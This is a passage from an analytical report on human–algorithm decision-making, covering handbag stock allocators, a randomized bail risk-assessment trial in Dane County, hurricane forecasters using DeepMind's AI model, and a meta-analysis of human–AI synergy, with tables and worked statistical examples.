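DeStefano and colleagues found that the two models performed similarly, which makes it less likely that allocators followed the learned model simply because it was better. But models with the same average accuracy can fail in different weeks. An allocator could see that the three-week average ignored a coming holiday, and would sometimes have been right to overrule it for that reason. She might also have trusted the learned model more because she knew its inputs included holidays, and neither response would be overconfidence.

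The researchers don't try to separate the effect of colleagues' involvement from the effect of opacity. They say allocators preferred the learned model because of the combination of the two. Testing that claim would require four versions of a model, and Tapestry's experiment had two.

| | Colleagues helped to build it | Colleagues weren't involved |
|---|---|---|
| Allocators can follow it | Not tested | Three-week average |
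| Allocators can't follow it | Learned model | Not tested |

If reducing overruling takes both an unreadable model and colleagues' involvement, allocators would still often overrule a readable model that colleagues had helped to build, or an unreadable one from an outside vendor. If colleagues' involvement is enough by itself, Tapestry could have had a readable model that allocators accepted. The experiment fits both possibilities, which lead to opposite advice about whether to buy an unreadable model.

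A company could test fairly cheaply whether seeing a formula changes how closely allocators follow its forecasts. It would show the three-week average's forecast with the formula for some decisions and without it for others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made the same comparison with apartment prices and found that seeing the formula had no consistent effect on how closely people followed ordinary predictions. Their participants had no experience of the Manhattan property market, whereas allocators know their stores and can more easily think of a reason why a forecast is wrong. Overconfident troubleshooting may therefore be mainly a problem with experts, but this is a guess until someone tests experts with and without the formula for the same model.

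### Overruling a model for better reasons

Evidence from two other workplaces counts against a general rule that companies should hide how their models work. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers used software that recommended prices during clearance sales, and many overruled it. In a study of seven sales campaigns described by IESE Business School, Zara gave managers feedback on the revenue they had earned and made that feedback easier to interpret. Afterwards, the managers who had overruled the software most often followed it more.

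Zara made the results of managers' decisions easier to understand, whereas Tapestry's allocators could see how a model worked. A list of the weeks in which an allocator overruled the model and lost money is harder for her to explain away than a formula, which she can dismiss by citing circumstances such as snow.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about the research, describes a field experiment on lending. Loan evaluators were much more likely to disagree with a model when its rationale seemed internally inconsistent, and those disagreements were much more likely to improve the final decision. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse, but people who overruled the model mainly when its rationale seemed inconsistent achieved synergy.

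The loan evaluators looked for contradictions in the model's rationale, while the allocators at Tapestry came up with their own explanations for why sales had been high or low. A contradiction is easier to check than a theory about shoppers, which may be why the evaluators' overrides were better. But a three-week average can't contain a contradiction, so an allocator who waited to find one would never overrule the average, even when she knew about the hotel.

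### A risk score in a bail court

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a field experiment they ran in Dane County. At a defendant's first hearing after an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go free before trial without depositing any money, and cash bail, which requires a deposit with the court first.

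The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, an explicit model that uses a defendant's criminal history and age. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime on six levels each, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with other information, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. Race and gender are not inputs.

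The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the assessment. The same judge decided both groups of cases, so differences between judges can't explain the results. The percentages below follow from the published counts for 1,891 cases.

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
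| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The assessment raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. It led to more cash bail for defendants the formula rated as risky and less for the others, while the overall share of defendants with cash bail stayed about the same.

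Disagreement fell by a little under a fifth, so the judge, like the radiologists, moved only a short way towards the machine.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

To judge whether the assessment improved decisions, the researchers must know which decisions were right. They count a signature bond as right if the defendant then stays out of trouble, and cash bail as right if the defendant would have caused trouble with a signature bond. But once the judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done with a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are visible.

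Comparing the defendants who received signature bonds doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who gave these bonds only to the safest tenth of defendants would have an excellent record with them but might have set cash bail unnecessarily for hundreds of others.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in errors without knowing how many errors there were. Suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants with these results:

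| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, came to court | 630 | 640 |
| Signature bond, missed court | 120 | 105 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 255 |

With the assessment, the judge wrongly gave signature bonds to 15 fewer people per 1,000 who then missed court. The number of unnecessary cash bails cannot be observed, but because people were split at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would come to court with a signature bond. If that number is 800, 170 of them got cash bail without the assessment and 160 with it. If it is 850, the figures are 220 and 210. The fall is 10 in both cases, so the two kinds of error together fall by 25 per 1,000 whatever the true number is.

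In general, let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the shares of all defendants who got a signature bond and missed court, with and without the assessment. Let $C_1$ and $C_0$ be the shares who got a signature bond and came to court. If an unnecessary cash bail is $k$ times as costly as a mistaken signature bond, then

$$\text{change in cost} = (M_1 - M_0) - k\,(C_1 - C_0)$$

In the example, with $k = 1$, this is −0.015 − 0.010 = −0.025.

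In the real data, the judge followed the recommendations more often, but the assessment made no significant difference to total errors, mistaken signature bonds or unnecessary cash bail, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that the judge became better at choosing when to overrule the formula.

This method assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behavior. It also assumes that an assessment in one case doesn't influence later cases. A judge who sees the scores for half the defendants may learn how they work and start to judge the other half in the same way, as participants in the apartment pilot did with a pricing formula. The trial would then underestimate the assessment's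 effect. To make the second assumption more credible, the researchers used only first-arrest cases, and an earlier analysis of the trial found evidence consistent with it.

The definition of a right decision is also incomplete. It counts cash bail as correct for people who would commit a new crime whether or not the judge set it, even though bail does not prevent the crime in those cases.

### The judge against the formula alone

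The formula alone did not decide any case in the trial, but researchers can calculate what it would have recommended in each one. Only the cases where the formula and the judge disagreed matter for comparing them. Among the 943 cases without the assessment, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 where the formula recommended cash bail, and set cash bail in 89 where it recommended a signature bond. Of these, the outcome of a signature bond can be observed only in the 195 cases where the judge gave one.

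Suppose 20 of the 195 defendants committed a new violent crime, so the judge was wrong about 20 and the formula about 175. The assumption most favourable to the formula is that none of the 89 would have committed one, which adds 89 errors to the judge's total. The judge then has 109 errors, still fewer than the formula's 175, so the formula is less accurate whatever the hidden outcomes are. Missed court dates are more common. If 60 of the 195 had missed court, the same assumption would give the judge 149 errors and the formula 135, so which of them was more accurate would depend on the hidden outcomes.

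Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate limits of this kind and narrow them by using both groups of cases. They find that always following the formula would lead to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, and to more total errors for violent crime. In their introduction, they say the same about total errors for missed court dates, but their later analysis doesn't clearly support this. In that analysis, the judge is clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who misses court.

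For violent crime, the judge is clearly better than the formula if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. Many people would put the ratio lower. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, for example, can't tell from these data whether the judge or the formula is better. The formula alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

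The formula did poorly partly because it was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases while the judge set it in about 25%. When an outcome is rare and both kinds of error count equally, a lenient decision-maker has an advantage. Only 5% of cases involved a new violent crime, so a judge who gave everyone a signature bond might make fewer errors on this measure than the real judge. The formula's cut-offs reflect the county's tolerance for risk, and the same risk scores might have done better with more lenient cut-offs. The trial is therefore good evidence against following this formula's recommendations automatically, but much weaker evidence that the judge is better at telling which defendants are risky.

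### The judge against a language model

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same method to compare the judge with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County and gave it the facts that the assessment uses. They then asked it to choose between release and cash bail, and to explain the choice afterward.

Llama 3 would also have set much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, for every outcome and for every group of defendants by race and gender. It made more errors overall.

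The comparison is weak evidence of how well a language model could do this job. The model's instructions were to set cash bail if the risks were "too high", but they didn't define that threshold or include examples of past defendants and what they did, so the model had to guess how strict the county wanted it to be. The judge could also use private information from the hearing. Newer models might do better, and researchers could test them on the same 1,891 cases without putting any defendant at risk.

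### Showing the score only in some cases

The assessment might still help in certain cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show it to the judge, using new crimes as the outcome. Their rule would show it only when the scores for missing court and for a new crime are fairly high and the violent crime flag is on. This would reduce the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. A similar rule for when the judge should simply follow the recommendation would reduce the error rate by 0.4 points under the least favourable assumption about hidden outcomes.

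These gains are small enough that a county might reasonably ignore them. They are also provisional, because the data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

### Control in the field

Field experiments involve people who know their work and are affected by the results. Tapestry's allocators had developed beliefs about their stores that no online participant could have, and the researchers could measure the effect in stockouts and revenue. By asking the allocators about their reasoning, the researchers also found an explanation that they would not have reached from the numbers alone.

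Researchers in a working company often can't change one thing at a time. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a 2025 experiment by Krakowski and colleagues with the sales force of a multinational drug company. The experiment changed work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to fit the use of AI to how individual salespeople think. If a company changes all of these together and sales rise, it learns that the combination works, which may be all it wants to know, but it can't tell which parts it could drop.

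The Dane County trial is better controlled, because the only planned difference between the two groups was whether the judge received the assessment. But it randomised cases rather than judges, so even a very large number of cases can't show how a judge with different habits would use the same scores.

Hidden outcomes are a problem in shops too. If an allocator sends 20 bags and the store sells 17, the company knows that 15 would have been too few. If she sends 15 and they all sell, nobody knows whether the store could have sold 30. This makes it hard to measure the accuracy of either of Tapestry's models on its own, and the claim that overruling caused the lower sales depends on the two being about equally good. Recording the day each store ran out would help, since a store that sold its last bag on Tuesday probably missed more sales than one that sold out on Saturday evening.

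## Hurricane forecasters with AI and physics models

A hurricane forecast doesn't change where the storm goes, so anyone can compare it with the storm's actual path a few days later. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have physics models, AI models, software that blends models, and their own judgement. They first used AI weather models in real-time operations in 2025, and *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors of each source for that season.

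### Two ways to compute a storm's track

A physics model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Observations, combined with an earlier forecast, supply the starting wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each box. The computer then calculates how these will change over the next few minutes. For wind, if we ignore air blowing in from neighbouring boxes, the calculation is roughly

$$\text{new wind} = \text{old wind} + \Delta t \times (a_{\text{pressure}} + a_{\text{rotation}} + a_{\text{friction}})$$

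where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and the three terms are accelerations. Air speeds up towards low pressure, the Earth's rotation bends its path, and friction slows it near the surface. Other equations cover heat, moisture and the conservation of mass. The result of each step is the starting point for the next.

A hurricane appears in the results as a whirl of air around low pressure, carried along by the surrounding winds, even though none of these equations describes a hurricane. Software finds the storm's centre at regular intervals and joins the positions into a track. Global models can predict tracks well with fairly large grid boxes, but a storm's strength depends on small-scale processes near its core, so the Center also uses regional hurricane models with much finer grids.

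An AI weather model learns from past weather data and contains no equations of motion. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained the model that the Center used. Its main training data were reconstructions of the world's weather every six hours from 1979 to early 2018. The model takes two consecutive states of the atmosphere and predicts the next. As with the handbag company's learned model, training brought its predictions closer to what followed. In the last stage of training, the model predicted up to eight steps (two days) ahead, using its own predictions as input for later steps.

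The model was also trained on the recorded positions and winds of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). It therefore outputs a storm's position and strength directly, along with the surrounding weather. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps and about a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. A random input makes each run slightly different, and a set of runs is called an ensemble. The ensemble had 50 runs in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. The Center's error figures use the ensemble's average forecast.

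The AI and physics models are not fully independent. DeepMind's model starts each forecast from the European weather centre's estimate of current conditions, which comes partly from a physics model. The reconstructions in its training data also come partly from a physics model. If the European estimate puts a pressure system in the wrong place, the AI forecast and the European physics forecast may both be wrong in the same direction.

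### From many tracks to one official forecast

The Center issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm. Each forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

Forecasters issue the forecast based on noon conditions at 3 p.m. Universal Time, but the noon run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physics model, isn't ready until about 4 p.m. They therefore use the 6 a.m. run, which software adjusts to fit the storm's observed position and strength at noon. If the earlier run had put the storm 15 miles too far west by noon, for example, the software would shift its track 15 miles east. Cangialosi and colleagues score these adjusted versions, so the comparison covers only guidance that forecasters could have used in time.

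The forecaster then decides which models best capture the storm and blends their forecasts, as Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, explains in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Live aircraft and satellite data help her judge the storm's current structure. She also looks at the Center's previous forecast, because emergency managers need consistency from one forecast to the next. She doesn't follow a formula, and there is no record of how much weight she gives each model.

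Software can also blend the forecasts. A plain consensus averages the forecasts of several models. A corrected consensus first adjusts each model for its past bias and then gives more weight to models that have been more accurate. Suppose three physics models put landfall 40 miles east, 10 miles west and 60 miles east of a town. On past storms, the first has averaged 20 miles too far east and the second 10 miles too far west, while the third has had no consistent bias. The corrected positions are 20 miles east of the town, at the town, and 60 miles east of it. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the corrected consensus is 22 miles east of the town, compared with 30 for a plain average of the original forecasts.

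### Errors in the 2025 season

The first table gives average track errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.15 miles). The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the movement of past storms.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind (AI) | Corrected consensus | Plain consensus | European model (physics) | American GFS (physics) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
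| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 88.8 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 141.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 191.0 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 241.9 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 293.5 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 377.2 |
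| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 428.8 |

The second gives average errors in the storm's maximum wind, in knots. It adds HAFS-A, one of the regional hurricane models.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind (AI) | Corrected consensus | HAFS-A (physics) | American GFS (physics) | European model (physics) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
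| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 23.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 25.8 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

The Center also covers the eastern Pacific, where the results were as follows.

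| Hours ahead | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Track: corrected consensus | Wind: official | Wind: DeepMind | Wind: corrected consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| 36 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 48 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 60 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 49.7 | 10.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
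| 72 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| 96 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 120 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

DeepMind's model beat the official track forecast at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues call its Atlantic lead slight, which seems too modest given that its error was 18% smaller at 60 and 72 hours. The official forecast was better there only at five days, by 3%. In the eastern Pacific, the model's error was 27% smaller at 96 hours.

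The official wind forecast was better than DeepMind's model at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was better only from 36 to 60 hours, by less than one knot. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) says the model beat the official Atlantic wind forecast across most periods, but the Center's final figures don't support that.

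Based on storms from 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind claims that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Atlantic track errors for 2025 are roughly consistent with this. DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, and the European physics model had the same error at about 49 hours. But the official forecast had that error at about 63 hours, so the gain over what the public already received was about nine hours.

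### Where forecasters still had an advantage

Forecasters did especially well on wind at short range. At 12 hours, the official error was about a knot smaller than DeepMind's in both oceans, probably because forecasters had information the model lacked. DeepMind's model predicts a storm's maximum wind but doesn't take the measured wind as an input. The software that adjusts its forecast can correct the starting value, but a forecaster who sees new aircraft data may also recognise that the storm's core is becoming better organised.

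This matters most in rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Center scores these forecasts by dividing correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official forecast beat all the real-time models, including DeepMind's, on this measure for the 2025 Atlantic storms. It also says that AI ensembles and better regional models made forecasters more confident about predicting rapid intensification, so part of the forecasters' success may have come from the AI.

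An independent University at Albany study, described in 中村 (2026), *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか*, found a related weakness in the AI model's forecasts for storms worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. The AI's average wind errors were smaller than those of the US hurricane model, but it tended to forecast storms that were too weak, and this bias grew at longer lead times. It also underestimated rapid intensification, and the true wind fell outside its stated range more often than it should have.

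Forecasters can adjust for a model that they know underestimates storm intensity, and so can a consensus forecast that corrects for bias. Understated uncertainty is harder to correct by eye. Fifty nearly identical tracks may be weaker evidence than they appear, because they all come from the same method and starting conditions and much of their agreement may be shared error.

Other AI models had much worse problems with wind. In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its physics model did, but it had essentially no skill at predicting wind. Local 10 attributes this largely to training on coarse reconstructions of past weather, which makes the model weaken hurricanes too quickly. DeepMind avoided much of the problem by adding the storm records to its training data. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that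 a learned correction reduced the European model's wind error to about a third on 2025 data, which brought it level with DeepMind's model and the official forecast. The correction was tested on past storms, so forecasters did not have it that season.

### How forecasters took up the AI models

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as years of learning about the new tools and building trust in them. The Center first tested the models with its partners. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began using AI output as guidance alongside the physics models. Brown says they first used it in operations in late June. Output from some of the AI models didn't always arrive on time, and DeepMind's was missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

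Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 track errors, but it fits the 2023 to 2025 seasons taken together better. In the Atlantic over that period, the official forecast was about as good as the leading consensus forecasts and better than the best single physics model. DeepMind's model was too new to be included in the three-year comparison.

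The Center and Google DeepMind both cite the case of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Hogsett says the AI models identified its likely track and strength very early. The GFS wrongly predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica. Four days before landfall, the official forecast showed it crossing western Jamaica, and the position was off by only about 11 nautical miles. The Center also predicted almost three days ahead that Melissa would make landfall in Category 5, the strongest class of hurricane. It had never before predicted that strength for a storm still in Category 1.

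Google DeepMind says its model helped the Center make this forecast, and it probably did, since Hogsett and his colleagues also found the model valuable. But nobody knows what the forecasters would have predicted without it. The official wind forecasts for Melissa beat every model at nearly every lead time, so the forecasters can't have just copied the AI.

Comparing the official forecast with the corrected consensus gives a rough idea of how much AI guidance helped in the 2025 season. Forecasters could see the tracks from DeepMind's model that year, but the consensus did not include them, because the Center added the model to some of its consensus forecasts only in 2026. The official track forecast beat the corrected consensus at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic in 2025, by up to 7%, whereas the two were about equal over the three years. This is consistent with the AI having helped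 forecasters, but one season is weak evidence, and they may have beaten the consensus for other reasons.

The forecasters could still have reduced their errors at most lead times by copying DeepMind's track every time, much as most of the radiologists would have done better by copying their AI. Their choice wasn't necessarily unreasonable, because the model had no record in live operations in June 2025 and it was hard to know beforehand which model would do best that season. Copying also might not have been the best use of the model. By the weighting formula, the official track at 72 hours should still get some weight unless the correlation between its errors and DeepMind's was above about 0.8.

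### The 2026 season so far as the figures show

By 2026 forecasters had a year's record to consult, and the pattern continued. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary forecast errors to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the corrected consensus was the most accurate.

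These figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. In 2026 the Atlantic had 10 named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, 10 of which became hurricanes, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026). In 2025 DeepMind's model led by 22% at five days in the eastern Pacific but was slightly behind in the Atlantic. Part of its larger lead in 2026 may therefore be due to where the storms were rather than to any improvement in the model.

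The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, hit the Florida panhandle on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) presents a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. More than three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The American and European physics ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Their AI counterparts predicted the track much better, though not as well as DeepMind's model. As of mid-October, DeepMind's track forecasts for the season were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans.

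For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a track farther east. The official forecast moved east gradually, and Franklin thought it found the right track sooner and with more consistent timing, even though its average error was larger.

### Blending by software

The US weather agency, NOAA, also runs a hybrid ensemble, which pools 31 physics forecasts with 31 AI forecasts. NOAA reports that the hybrid beats both the physics ensemble and the AI ensemble. But NOAA was assessing its own system, and an overall score for weather forecasts wouldn't show how well the hybrid handles hurricanes. There is still good reason to expect some gain.

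Averaging 31 runs of a physics model, each with slightly different starting conditions, reduces some of the random error. It can't remove an error that all 31 runs share, such as one caused by a poor approximation of thunderstorms. An AI model has different faults, so its errors are only partly correlated with those of the physics runs, and adding its forecasts to the average can cancel part of the shared error.

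The Center's figures for physics models show the same effect. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the plain consensus had a smaller track error than every individual physics model at all eight lead times. At 72 hours, its error was 64.7 nautical miles, compared with 71.0 for the best individual model. Averaging couldn't have done this if the models had all made the same mistakes. Adding four early AI models to the Center's consensus would have reduced its track errors on the storms of 2023 by up to 11% at the longer lead times, even though those models forecast wind very poorly.

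Equal weighting works poorly when one family of models is much better than the other. If the AI's errors have a spread of 70 miles and the physics ensemble's have a spread of 100, an equal blend beats the AI alone only when the correlation between their errors is below about 0.34, which is hard to meet for models that share starting data. Isaias illustrates the risk, because if half the forecasts are on time and half are a day late, their average is half a day late. In the Atlantic in 2025, the plain consensus did worse than the European model at four and five days, when the GFS had very large errors.

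A corrected consensus can give a poor model less weight, and in that season its Atlantic track errors were 11% to 15% smaller than those of the plain consensus. But its corrections are based on past storms, and from 2023 to 2025 the plain consensus was slightly better at the longer lead times, perhaps because the models' biases had changed.

Pooling also helps with the AI's overconfidence. Suppose the members of each ensemble have a spread of 60 miles, and the two ensembles are centred 100 miles apart. The pooled ensemble has a spread of 78 miles, which gives an emergency manager a better picture of the risk than either ensemble alone. A single averaged track would not show that disagreement, just as the blended figure of 22.5 bags did not show the gap between 15 and 30.

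### What a hurricane season can and cannot show

Errors in hurricane forecasting are unusually easy to detect. The forecasts have real consequences, and the specialists who make them find out within days how far off they were. Outsiders can check the results too, which is useful because Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, who produced many of the error figures, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on its model.

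The five-day comparison for the Atlantic in 2025 uses 59 forecasts, but they come from at most 11 named storms. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same errors, so they provide much less information than forecasts for 59 different storms would. One storm can also change the ranking. Melissa alone raised the GFS's average Atlantic track error by roughly 20% to 30% at four to seven days. DeepMind's success in a second season is therefore more convincing than the exact size of its lead in either season.

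Forecasters also try to keep the official forecast from changing much between updates, which is not a goal of DeepMind's model. Suppose new model runs put a storm's five-day position 60 miles east of the last official forecast, and the forecaster moves hers only 30 miles east. If the shift is real, her forecast has an avoidable 30-mile error for six hours. If the next runs shift back, she has spared the public a 60-mile swing in each direction. Local 10 says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this stability. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day forecasts changed less between updates than those of the leading physics models and consensus forecasts.

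When the official track is less accurate than DeepMind's, there are at least two possible explanations: forecasters may give the AI too little weight, or they may deliberately adjust their forecasts slowly. The error tables can't distinguish between these, because nobody randomly assigned forecasters to work with or without AI or recorded how much each one changed her forecast after seeing the AI's.

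The Center could test how well forecasters use AI, and separately how much accuracy they give up for consistency, without affecting public safety. Alongside the official forecast, a second forecaster would draft a track that nobody outside the Center sees, with AI guidance on randomly chosen storms and without it on the rest. She would first write down her most accurate estimate, then the forecast she would issue after allowing for consistency. The difference in accuracy between the two would measure the loss from consistency, and comparing her first estimates with and without AI would show how well she uses it. The trial would need several seasons, because the 538 forecasts the Center issued across the two oceans in 2025 came from only a few dozen storms.

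## What the pooled results of many experiments show

The hurricane forecasters beat their best model on some forecasts and lost to it on others, and the laboratory results were just as mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) put the results of 106 experiments on one scale and averaged them, a method called meta-analysis. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the requirements. Many tested several tasks or displays, which gave 370 results in all.

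### The average result

The experiments measured different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this is

$$g = \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If planners judge 100 bags each and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.5 means 5 fewer correct answers on average.

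On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation; g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (no synergy; g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the example, planners with AI would get about 6 more bags right than planners without it, but about 2 fewer than the better of the planners and the AI working alone.

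The longer version of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares teams with the AI alone in every experiment. The average effect was 0.30, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.62, so teams may have done slightly better than AI. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *Humans and AI* (2024), therefore isn't quite right to say that teams failed to surpass AI on its own. The −0.23 comes from the harder test for synergy.

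The augmentation figure may be too high. Less precise studies tended to report larger gains over the person alone, as happens when researchers or journals hold back disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy. A referee also notes in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that augmentation may just reflect a stronger AI improving a weaker person's results, and that Google and Word help people in the same sense.

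Another referee objected to judging teams by average performance. Hospitals and courts keep people involved largely because they worry about rare, serious errors, which hardly affect an average. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. But the pooled results don't show that people catch the rare errors, so the objection is only a reason to test whether they do.

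### How much the results vary

The interval of −0.39 to −0.07 is the uncertainty in the average effect, and the effect of one company's system could fall well outside it. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the results reflects something other than sampling error. They put the variance of the true effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If these effects roughly follow a normal curve, 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9, and about four in ten are positive. Similarly, 44% of the 315 results that measured decision accuracy showed synergy.

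Some of the variation comes from the scale itself. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person judges 15 images, luck raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 13 points. With 500 images, it rises to only 5.4. A team that falls 5 points short of the AI would therefore have a g of −0.39 in the 15-image test and −0.93 in the 500-image test.

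Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table shows the average g for synergy.

| Experiments in which | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| people made a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| people created something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
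| people saw an explanation | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| people saw no explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| people saw the AI's confidence | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| people didn't see its confidence | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

### Who was better alone

The largest difference by far is between the first two rows. The AI working alone did better than the person working alone in 249 of the 370 results, and the person did better in 121. Weighting the two averages by these counts gives −0.21, close to the overall average. If each had done better in half the results, the same calculation would give −0.04, and if the AI had done better in 90% of them, it would give −0.44. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks and AI systems researchers chose. A planner who knows whether she or the model has the better record can ignore the overall average and start from whichever of the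 first two rows applies.

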